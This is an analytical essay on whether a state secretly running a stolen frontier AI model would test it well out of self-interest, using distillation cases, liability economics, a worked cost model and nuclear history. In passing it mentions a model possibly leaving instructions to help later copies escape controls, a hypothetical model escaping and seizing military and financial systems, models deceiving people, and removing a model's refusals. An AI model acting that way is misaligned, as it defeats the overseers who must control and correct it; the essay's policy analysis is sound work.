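# Whether Self-Interest Can Replace Outside Scrutiny When a State Secretly Runs a Stolen AI Model

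## What a state gains by stealing a model, and what scrutiny it leaves behind

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. A few companies build these models at great cost, and the leading American developers mostly keep theirs on servers they control, answering requests that customers send in. A state that could neither build nor buy such a model might steal one and run it in secret for espionage, weapons research or work on its own AI. A state body that runs an AI model while hiding that it does so is called a secret operator.

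Models in open use are examined by people who do not answer to the operator, such as independent testers, regulators, researchers, users, journalists and courts. A model run in secret gets almost none of this outside scrutiny.

Some people hold that losing outside scrutiny matters little. A state that ran a dangerous model carelessly would suffer part of the harm from an accident, so it has a reason to test the model well even if nobody is watching. This self-interest argument depends on four premises: enough of the harm must fall on the operator, care must be worth the delay it causes, the officials in charge must act on the state's interest and not merely their own, and the people inside the programme must be able to see the failures they are guarding against. Few thefts of this kind have come to light, so much of the evidence comes from secret nuclear, military and cryptographic programmes,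 which only partly resemble a secret AI programme.

### Weights, distillation and stolen access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations, called the model's architecture, and turns the result back into text. Training takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. Anyone who has that file, knows the architecture and owns enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

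Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, although American officials call both theft. The copier sends requests to somebody else's model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The original weights never leave the developer's servers. The second model can learn only what shows in the answers, and it usually falls short of the original. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models and end up with similar ones that they sell more cheaply.

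Criminals also steal access to hosted AI services by getting hold of a company's keys and running the model at the company's expense. Google and its security firm Mandiant investigated several such cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The victim can end this kind of theft by cancelling the keys, but nobody can cut off a thief's access to a copied file of weights in this way.

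### The public record in late 2026

The main official document on distillation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the American signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, issued on 8 September. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies hid behind resellers known as transfer stations and spread their requests over many accounts.

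Parts of the advisory are quite specific, such as the allegation that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Other parts are imprecise. For example, the agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Anthropic had already made a similar complaint, claiming that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) repeats the figure alongside a denial from the Chinese foreign ministry. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry went further, replying that the United States had itself distilled Chinese models extensively. In a joint report of 20 November, the House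 Homeland Security Committee (2026) nonetheless found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The public knows far less about stolen weights. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. Alexandra Alper, the Reuters reporter who saw the letters, added in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026), a French version of her story, that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known.

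Five months earlier, in April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley had sent similar questions to nine AI companies. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes one to Amazon, asking how many Chinese nationals on its staff had privileged access to weights. Such questions give a fair idea of how little Congress knows. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In September, Google's threat analysts named weights among the "high-value targets for espionage" in a report that CNN covered.

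The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A distiller has to send every request through the developer's own service, where it leaves traces. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs that the agencies tell developers to look for, including accounts that run day and night without human pauses and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately. A developer that suspects distillation can quietly send the account to a weaker model, but after a theft of weights it has, at best, the traces of one intrusion. Outsiders cannot say whether any state is already running a stolen frontier model.

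### What the thief has and what it lacks

For many purposes, a working model is all a state needs. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee wrote in about an hour and that offers more reasoning than evidence, explains why a state might steal one. The state could train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. It could also steal a model that the developer has not yet released. In Banerjee's invented example, such a model makes AI research five times faster, and the thief could speed up its own research by the same factor if it had enough chips and researchers to use the model. A lagging country may be short of both.

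Banerjee also explains why a state would keep a stolen model secret. It would earn little by selling access, since it probably could not match the developer's prices. A public service would also expose the theft. If the developer had trained the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase, it could recognise its own product by typing the phrase into the suspect service. The state would also suffer diplomatically if the theft became known. Stealing a model therefore almost requires secrecy. Unlike a state that had bought its model, the state could hardly invite foreign testers to examine it without confessing to the theft.

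The main thing the thief lacks is knowledge about the model. It can learn the architecture from the weights, but little else about how the developer made them, such as what data went in, what went wrong during development, which tests an earlier version failed and what the developer did about it. Banerjee thinks that a thief capable of taking the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too, so the gap may be narrower in practice. Even a thief with the documents would not have the developer's team, so an engineer who saw the model do something strange could not ask the person who ran that part of the training.

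*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose whether each model they use internally is a variant of a public one, how it scores on tests for misaligned behaviour (the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend), how the company tried to defeat its own safeguards, and which kinds of conduct its monitors watch for. The developer's staff can look these things up, but a thief with only the weights would have to find out most of them from scratch.

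A state that steals a model also leaves behind the developer's monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system Anthropic oversees. Many protections of this kind, such as content filters, monitoring software and limits on who may do what, are separate from the weights, so a state that steals the weights has to build its own or go without.

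A state that steals a model also does not get the developer's later fixes. When the developer learns of a fault, it can retrain the model or add a filter for its customers, but the stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. The state may well read about the fault in the newspapers, but it has to devise its own repair. This usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour, and it can introduce new faults.

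### The channels of outside scrutiny

Testing before release can show that a safeguard does not work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safety filters. Among other weaknesses, the testers found universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals on all kinds of requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. Outside testing in the United States still depends heavily on the companies' goodwill. *'Beyond our control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress to require outside evaluators inside AI companies.

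Regulators can learn of an accident that a company would not have announced. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the law gives the state no independent way to check what it receives. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have on-site inspectors with live access to monitoring data.

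Independent researchers look for faults that the developer had no reason or no wish to look for, and they work best when they have the model's weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, defended open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, arguing in part that publishing the weights lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. An open-weight model resembles a stolen one in that the developer cannot watch what people do with it, as CBS News explains. But researchers all over the world can study an open-weight model and publish what they find, while a secret operator has only its own staff to study a stolen one.

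Very large numbers of people use a released model in ways that no tester thought of, and they complain when it fails. A secret operator's users are a few officials with similar training and tasks, who may hesitate to report that an important system is misbehaving.

Journalists can reveal that an organisation knew of a problem and said nothing, often because an employee has talked to them. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make meaningful improvements once a problem becomes visible.

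Courts act after someone has been harmed, but a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its managers testify under oath, which may establish who knew about a fault and when. Someone harmed by a secret operator would have trouble even naming a defendant, and states have broad immunity from lawsuits in one another's courts.

### What vanishes when a model stays in-house

The closest thing to a secret operator that researchers have been able to study is an AI company that uses a model only internally. Kwon and Casper write that outsiders usually learn about a model through its market release, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by rivals. A model used only internally produces none of these signals, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

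They add that internal models are often riskier to begin with. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them edit code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Because no customer needs a stable version, internal models also change continuously, and test results from a few months ago may describe a system that no longer exists. Regulators need information to oversee such models but could get it only through oversight. A 2025 federal bill would let officials demand a company's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

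A state that secretly runs a stolen model is in a worse position than Anthropic or OpenAI. The public knows that these companies exist and build models. California protects some of their employees who report dangers, and the companies must file reports about internal use, even if nobody verifies them. They also built their models themselves, so they have the records and the engineers in-house. The state gives up outside scrutiny by operating in secret, and it never had the developer's records or engineers.

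The comparison overstates the loss of scrutiny when the stolen model has already been released. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even when customers can use it too. They chose this wider definition to avoid missing models that do safety-critical work in-house. Under it, a model can be publicly examined and used in secret at the same time. A state that steals a released model can read everything outsiders have published about the original, and those findings will broadly apply to its copy until the state starts to modify it. There may be no published findings about an unreleased model, which Banerjee considers the more valuable one to steal.

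### Secret, untested and unaccountable

A programme can be secret without being untested or unaccountable. A model is secret when outsiders do not know that the operator runs it, and untested when nobody has looked hard for its failures. An operator is unaccountable when nobody independent of it can demand answers, stop the work or impose a penalty.

In practice, either of these conditions can occur without the other. An unreleased model inside an AI company may be almost unknown to the public and still have been tested thoroughly, partly by invited outsiders. David Rein of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and posts the result online has made an untested model that is public.

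Openness does not guarantee accountability either. After OpenAI disclosed a serious cybersecurity incident in the summer of 2026, members of Congress sent it 23 questions, including whether any model had left instructions to help later copies escape the company's controls. The Next Web reported that they complained OpenAI had still not released the relevant logs, but they at least knew the logs existed and could ask for them.

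Secrecy prevents accountability unless the state sets up an independent body with access to the programme, because nobody can demand answers about a programme they have never heard of. The effect of secrecy on testing is less certain. A secret operator can hire able testers, give them time and act on what they find, and according to the self-interest argument it will. Even if it does, good testing would not make the operator accountable.

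## The self-interest argument in its strongest form

A secret operator has a clear reason to test a stolen model even without outside inspectors. Suppose an intelligence agency uses one to write software for its own networks. If the model deletes files, leaks secrets or gets around the limits its users have set, the agency loses data, time and perhaps informants, possibly before anyone outside notices.

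The self-interest argument starts from a government's desire to keep its power and its secrets. Cruel governments have this desire as well as kind ones, so the argument applies even to a state that steals an AI model and probably has little goodwill towards foreigners.

### The four premises

A defender can make a good case for each of the four premises: that an accident would hurt the state, that avoiding it is worth the delay, that the officials act in the state's interest, and that their tests can find the failures. On harm, a state arguably has more at stake than an AI company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company can lose no more than it can pay, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than that. A government cannot go bankrupt and walk away in the same way, because it rules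 the people and owns many of the networks that an accident at home would hit. Secrecy raises the stakes further, since an accident that outsiders noticed could expose the theft.

The state is not selling the model, so it has no customers who might leave for a rival product and no investors waiting for revenue. Delaying use for a few more months of testing may therefore do it fairly little harm, at least when it is not racing another state. The officials in such a sensitive programme are probably few and senior, and an authoritarian leader can punish carelessness far more harshly than a company's board can.

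Insiders also have some advantages as testers. They hold the weights, so they can run the model as often as they like, watch its internal calculations and try out changes. They know what the agency will use the model for and can test it on classified material that the agency would never show an outsider.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Even an operator that stands to lose everything will miss a fault its tests cannot reveal, and excellent testers achieve little if their superiors will not wait for the results.

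### Replacing scrutiny or reducing the need for it

The claim that self-interest will take care of safety has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the operator will do some of the testing that outsiders would otherwise have demanded. This is hard to dispute, since an agency would be foolish to connect an untested model to its own networks, and most agencies would avoid doing so. In the stronger version, the operator will do so much of that testing that outsiders would have little left to add. Only the stronger version would make the loss of outside scrutiny unimportant.

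Judging the stronger claim requires a standard for "enough", and Askell and colleagues offer one. They call an AI system responsibly developed if most people would consider its risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A secret operator might meet the first condition, but it can hardly meet the second, because most people will never see its evidence.

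Economists have a similar dispute about ordinary products. A company that must compensate the people it harms already has a reason to be careful, so safety rules might add little. Askell and colleagues mention that scholars disagree on whether it is efficient to use compensation and rules together. But even those who think one of the two is enough would keep either courts or regulators, which are both forms of outside scrutiny that a secret operator does not face.

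### Waltz and the careful nuclear state

The best-known parallel to the self-interest argument comes from nuclear strategy. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that new nuclear states have every reason to take good care of their warheads, because a warhead that struck another country by accident could bring a nuclear attack in return. He was answering the fear that such states would be too unstable or too backward to look after their weapons.

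Waltz thought rulers did not need to be wise, as long as they wanted to have a country left to rule. Two of his examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many Westerners thought too reckless to trust with nuclear weapons. Amin stopped provoking Britain when it seemed British troops might come, and Gaddafi, despite his rhetoric, kept his 1977 clashes with Egypt from escalating. Waltz also did not think civilians had to be in charge. In his view, generals may be more cautious than politicians because they dislike fighting under conditions they do not understand.

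He also addressed the worry about competence. A state needs highly trained scientists and engineers to build a bomb, he argued, and a state that buys one must hire technicians to maintain it. A small arsenal is also easier to control than a large one. He pointed out that the early American, Soviet and Chinese arsenals were crude and that relations between these countries were then at their worst, yet all three kept control of their weapons. This record was encouraging, but it covered only a handful of states over a few decades.

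Waltz's argument partly applies to a stolen AI model. The state that runs one also has a country to lose, and a ruler who fears catastrophe will not want a careless programme. But the penalty in his argument comes from a rival that sees a warhead land and can strike back. Harm from a secretly run model may be hard to trace. If it can't be traced, no rival will punish the operator, and self-interest will lead to care only if the accident itself would harm the operator enough.

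The point about competence carries over less well. Building a bomb proves that a state has experts, while copying a file of weights proves only that it has good spies. The state still needs engineers to run the model, as Waltz's buyer needs technicians, but running a model takes much less understanding than making one. A state can also frighten its enemies for decades with a warhead kept in storage, but a model is useful only when people run it, so the operator takes some risk every day.

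Waltz gave far more attention to deliberate attacks than to accidents. His reasoning is strongest when a leader is deciding whether to strike, and nobody makes such a decision before an accident. His best-known critic, Scott Sagan, replied that military organisations, which have their own interests, look after the weapons.

### Chinese leaders on losing control

Many leaders also see danger in AI itself, apart from anything a rival might do. Much of the public evidence comes from China, though the self-interest argument would apply to any state that stole a model. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under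 human control at all times. Xi made the same appeal to Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report that relies on China's state news agency.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, has given a reason to take such words seriously. He argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The party will not share power with voters or with its own billionaires, so it would not willingly hand power to a machine. If he is right, China's leaders have about as strong a motive for caution as a government can have.

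Fear of losing power gives officials a reason to avoid the most extreme accidents, but little reason to look for smaller faults. A stolen model that slips errors into intelligence reports or leaves a hole in a ministry's network does not bring down the Party. Officials would have to care about these faults for more ordinary reasons.

The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short commentaries on Xi's speech, disagree somewhat about what he meant. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. She finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An operator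 tests for what it fears, so an agency that understood control as political obedience might check a stolen model thoroughly for forbidden opinions and hardly at all for deception.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says officials in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and began to take it more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about the pattern, self-interest takes effect only once officials believe that their own models are dangerous. A state that stole a frontier model would reach the frontier at once, perhaps before its officials had come to believe this.

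Other prominent figures in China have made statements like Xi's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, collected some of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, warned in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. MIRI chose these quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate with other countries, so they are not a balanced sample.

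Overall, the statements make it believable that China's leaders see a loss of control as a threat to themselves, which gives some support to the premise that an accident would hurt the operator. They are weaker evidence of what a secret programme would do, because public warnings are easy to make and Xi did not mention military or intelligence use of AI in his speech.

### Ordinary reasons for care

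Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain why a company that cared only about profit would still try to make its AI systems safe. Customers who know a product is dangerous will refuse to buy it or will pay less for it. A company that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation, may have to pay the people it injures, and invites stricter regulation of its industry. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years, these losses outweigh what it would save by neglecting safety. Its employees and investors may also not want to hurt anyone.

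The paper makes something close to the self-interest argument, but about companies. Askell and colleagues expect a company that is certain to be first with a new kind of system to invest in safety to the extent that the market, the courts and regulators reward it. But they mainly argue that competition weakens these incentives, which they already consider weaker in AI than in most industries.

Nearly every incentive Askell and colleagues list depends on outsiders finding out about failures. Customers cannot avoid a product whose dangers they do not know, and a court cannot award damages for an accident nobody has reported. Askell and colleagues suggest that pharmaceutical companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for most of the harm they cause, but a secret operator escapes all three.

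A state that secretly runs a stolen model still bears the direct damage when the model fails. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues observe that companies will not treat a widespread failure as someone else's problem if it harms them or their customers, though they may still give the harm too little weight. A secret operator is usually its own customer, so this footnote describes its position better than the rest of the paper does. The people involved may also still act decently, although an engineer who objects to something in a secret programme has few people to tell.

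### Restraint among Chinese developers

In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models that they had made less capable of breaking into other people's computers, the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November. Tencent trained its Hy4 model to find and repair software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent's own security specialists then tested Hy4 and found no sign that it gave hackers more help.

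*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's published figures for the cut. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cut and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The company therefore gave up about 10 of the 57 percentage points it could have gained over K3. Nobody outside the company had checked these figures when Constantin reported them.

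This shows that developers will give up some capability to reduce a risk, but it is weak evidence of how a secret operator would behave. Moonshot and Tencent were planning to let anyone download their weights, and they wanted to prevent misuse by strangers. A secret agency decides who uses its model, and it may well have stolen the model for espionage, in which case it wanted the hacking ability. Even Moonshot had to train the more dangerous version to make its comparison.

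The companies were also under pressure from their government. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, banning the export of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the ministries would take comments for a month, but companies had to register such exports immediately. Ding and Anderson report that the proposed ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A company that put a skilled hacking model online for foreigners to download might have violated it.

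The draft cannot explain everything, because Moonshot announced its model only a week later and must have chosen the training data before that. But Moonshot may have expected the rules. In July, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, was already predicting more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies could publish.

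The ministry's stated reasons do not suggest that the government itself wants to do without AI that writes attack code. In *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson warned of what could happen if malicious groups got hold of such AI. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such abilities as strategic assets. A government can stop its companies from sharing this kind of AI and still keep it for its own use.

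Concern for reputation probably played a part too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage their standing. That fear gives a company a reason to fix safety faults, but also a reason to hide them.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much testing the argument would lead one to expect if all four premises were true. A state has stolen a model. If it puts the model to work at once, there is a 20% chance of an accident. Each month of testing and repair halves that chance, so after t months it is 0.20 × 2^(−t). Every month of delay costs the state 1 unit, which stands for whatever a month's use of the model is worth to it, and an accident would cost it 20 units. The officials in charge know these numbers and want only to keep the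 state's total expected cost as low as possible:

total cost = t + 20 × 0.20 × 2^(−t)

| Months of testing | Remaining risk | Cost of delay | Expected cost of an accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.47 | 7.2% | 1.47 | 1.44 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The first month of testing cuts the chance of losing 20 units by ten percentage points. That is worth 2 units and costs 1, so the state tests. The second month saves 1 unit, which only matches its cost, and the third saves half a unit. A state that can stop at any moment stops after about 1.5 months, when the remaining risk (the chance of an accident after testing stops) is 7.2%.

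The exact stopping point follows from a simple rule. When a risk halves every month, it is falling at any given moment at a monthly rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, times its current size. A little more testing therefore saves, per month, the damage times the remaining risk times ln 2. The operator stops when this saving has shrunk to the monthly cost of delay:

counted damage × remaining risk × ln 2 = monthly cost

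and therefore

remaining risk = monthly cost ÷ (counted damage × ln 2)

With the numbers above, this gives 1 ÷ (20 × 0.69), or 7.2%. "Counted damage" is the damage the decision-makers take into account, which here is all 20 units.

The terms in the rule come from the argument's premises. The damage counted in the rule depends on how much of the harm falls on the state and on whether its officials care about that harm as the state would. The rule also includes what the state loses with each month of delay. The ln 2 comes from the premise that the tests work and keep halving the risk for as long as they continue. A real operator would have to guess all of these numbers.

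The rule does not depend on the model's initial risk. If the chance of an accident had been 40% at the start, the state would have tested for one more month and stopped at the same 7.2%. If it had been 5%, the state would not have tested at all. An operator that follows its own interest stops when more testing is no longer worth it to the operator, even if the model is still unsafe by anyone else's standard.

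The self-interest argument is stronger when the state has more to lose. Each doubling of the counted damage halves the remaining risk and adds only one month of testing. At 200 units the state would test for 4.8 months and accept a risk of 0.7%, and at 2,000 units it would test for 8.1 months and accept 0.07%. If Tegmark is right that losing control of a model could end the Party's rule, the counted damage from such an accident is enormous, and a few extra months of testing would make the risk very low.

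With the original 20 units, self-interest alone removes nearly two thirds of the risk, which is good support for the weaker claim. The stronger claim holds only if outsiders accept about a 7% chance of an accident. An outsider who insisted on 1% would want the state to test for 4.3 months. The state would then expect to lose about 4.5 units in all, compared with 4 if it used the model without testing, so it would have no reason of its own to agree.

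## When the harm falls on people abroad

In the worked example, the state suffered all 20 units of damage from an accident. An accident with a real model could also hurt people in other countries, and a state that cares only about itself has no reason to test for their sake. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning harm that an actor causes to others and does not take into account. For example, a factory that dumps waste into a river saves the price of a filter, while fishermen downstream lose their catch.

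### Who pays for an accident

The self-interest argument is strongest for accidents that would also badly harm the operator. Suppose a stolen model escapes its operator's control, copies itself onto other computers and begins to take over military and financial systems. The government that ran it could hardly expect to avoid the damage. As the worked example showed, an operator with that much to lose would test until very little risk remained.

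Even this government counts only its own loss. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy an AI that can do all human mental work, where a failure by either would ruin both. Each counts only its own ruin, though together they would lose twice as much, so both deploy earlier than would be best for the pair. Likewise, in the worked example, an operator that counts half of the damage accepts twice the remaining risk. When the operator has a great deal to lose, though, twice the best level of risk can still be small.

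Tan also reaches a bleaker result, that the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not slow the race, because a player who waits still faces ruin if the rival's system fails. This result assumes that waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely and that the loser of the race ends up with almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals still deciding whether to race can settle on restraint if they would lose more from ruin than they would gain from winning. In Tan's model, the race is already under way.

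An accident at home would hurt the state, though less than a loss of control would. If the model wipes a province's tax records or cuts off its electricity, the government has to pay for repairs and deal with an angry public. But a government may not count all the harm to its own citizens. It probably cares more about damage to its ministries and army than about damage to a remote region or an unpopular minority, especially if it controls the news.

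Democracies have discounted such harm too. The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and fallout drifted over families living downwind. Congress apologised and offered them compensation in 1990. In the worked example, the state starts testing only if it counts at least 7.2 of the 20 units of harm. A state that counted 5 would use the model immediately, without testing, and accept the full 20% risk.

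The argument that self-interest can replace outside scrutiny is weakest when only foreigners suffer. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, corrupts patient records while searching a foreign hospital's network for documents. The operator loses nothing unless someone finds out who did it. If the hospital belongs to a rival state, some officials may welcome the damage.

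When an operator tests a stolen model for its own benefit, foreigners get some protection too. A model that deletes files at random will do so everywhere, so an operator that fixes the fault to protect its own networks also protects the foreign hospital. But foreigners get only as much testing as the operator wants for itself, and the operator can also choose protections that work only at home. Several Russian-speaking ransomware gangs, for example, write programs that check a computer's language settings and leave Russian machines alone. An agency could likewise train a stolen model to stay away from its own country's systems, or put a filter on its own networks, without making the model safer for anyone else.

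### Ten times the best risk

Suppose an accident does 20 units of harm to the state, as before, and another 180 to people abroad. An operator that counted all 200 would test for about 4.8 months and stop at a remaining risk of 0.72%. A self-interested operator counts only the state's 20, so it still stops after about 1.5 months, with a remaining risk of 7.2%. That is ten times the risk that would be best for everyone together, even though the operator has made no mistake and its tests work perfectly.

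The extra 3.3 months of testing would leave the state about 2 units worse off, after allowing for its own lower risk, and would reduce the expected harm to foreigners by nearly 12. In principle, foreign governments could give the state something worth 5 units in return for longer testing, and both sides would be better off. But they would have to know about the programme and be able to check that the state had done the tests.

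### When liability is enough

Governments deal with externalities at home mainly by making people pay for the harm they cause or by setting safety rules in advance. If the factory must compensate the fishermen for their losses, it will buy the filter without an inspector telling it to. Liability therefore gives the factory the stake that the self-interest argument needs.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the people creating a risk or the authorities know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the people creating the risk know it best, can pay for all the harm and expect their victims to sue. The case for safety rules grows stronger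 when these conditions fail.

Neither liability nor regulation works perfectly alone. In a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulators get the rules wrong because they know too little, and liability leaves people less careful than they should be because some will never be sued or could not pay. The model generally favours using both. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), an earlier version of the first paper, adds that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment usually need direct rules.

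A secret operator has a poor view of the harm its model does abroad, even though it knows what it uses the model for and no foreign regulator even knows the model is running. If its agent breaks a server in another country, the people there see the damage without knowing the cause. The operator could find the cause in the agent's logs, but it may never learn that there was any damage to explain.

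A state can usually pay for the harm, since it cannot go bankrupt as a company can. But being able to pay makes it careful only if someone can force it to, and secrecy does the most harm by making that difficult. Victims would struggle to work out whom to sue, and a state they suspected could deny everything. Even with proof, they would usually face state immunity.

The cost of running courts and regulators, the last item on Shavell's list, hardly matters for an operator that faces neither.

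### Harm that comes back

Defenders of the self-interest argument can reasonably reply that a state can bear some of the loss it causes abroad even if no court ever makes it pay. The damage may spread back into its own territory (spillback), the victims' governments may retaliate, or the accident may expose the programme and embarrass the state.

The worked example shows how much this could help. The operator counts its own 20 units of harm plus whatever share of the 180 it expects to come back to it.

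| Share of the foreign harm that comes back | Damage the operator counts | Months of testing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.5 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 38 | 2.4 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 110 | 3.9 | 1.3% |
| All | 200 | 4.8 | 0.72% |

If even a tenth of the harm comes back to the operator, the remaining risk falls by almost half. But the operator will take more care only if it expects this penalty before the accident. Two military disasters and one recent AI accident give some idea of how much of the harm has come back.

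### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, would take almost no part in the reaction, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the explosion.

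Fallout fell like snow on the inhabited atolls to the east. American forces evacuated 28 of their own servicemen from one of these atolls the next day, and the people of Rongelap the day after. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, announced that 236 residents had unexpectedly received some radiation, that nobody had burns and that all were well. Within days, people from Rongelap were losing their hair and developing burns.

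The fallout also covered the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, which had stayed outside the danger zone the United States had announced. The whole crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

Greater concern for the islanders would not have corrected the physics error that caused the high yield, but it might have given them a wider margin of safety. In 1946 the United States moved the people of Rongelap away before testing much smaller bombs at Bikini. In 1954 it left them in place, and the commanders went ahead with the test even after forecasters warned them that the winds were becoming less favourable.

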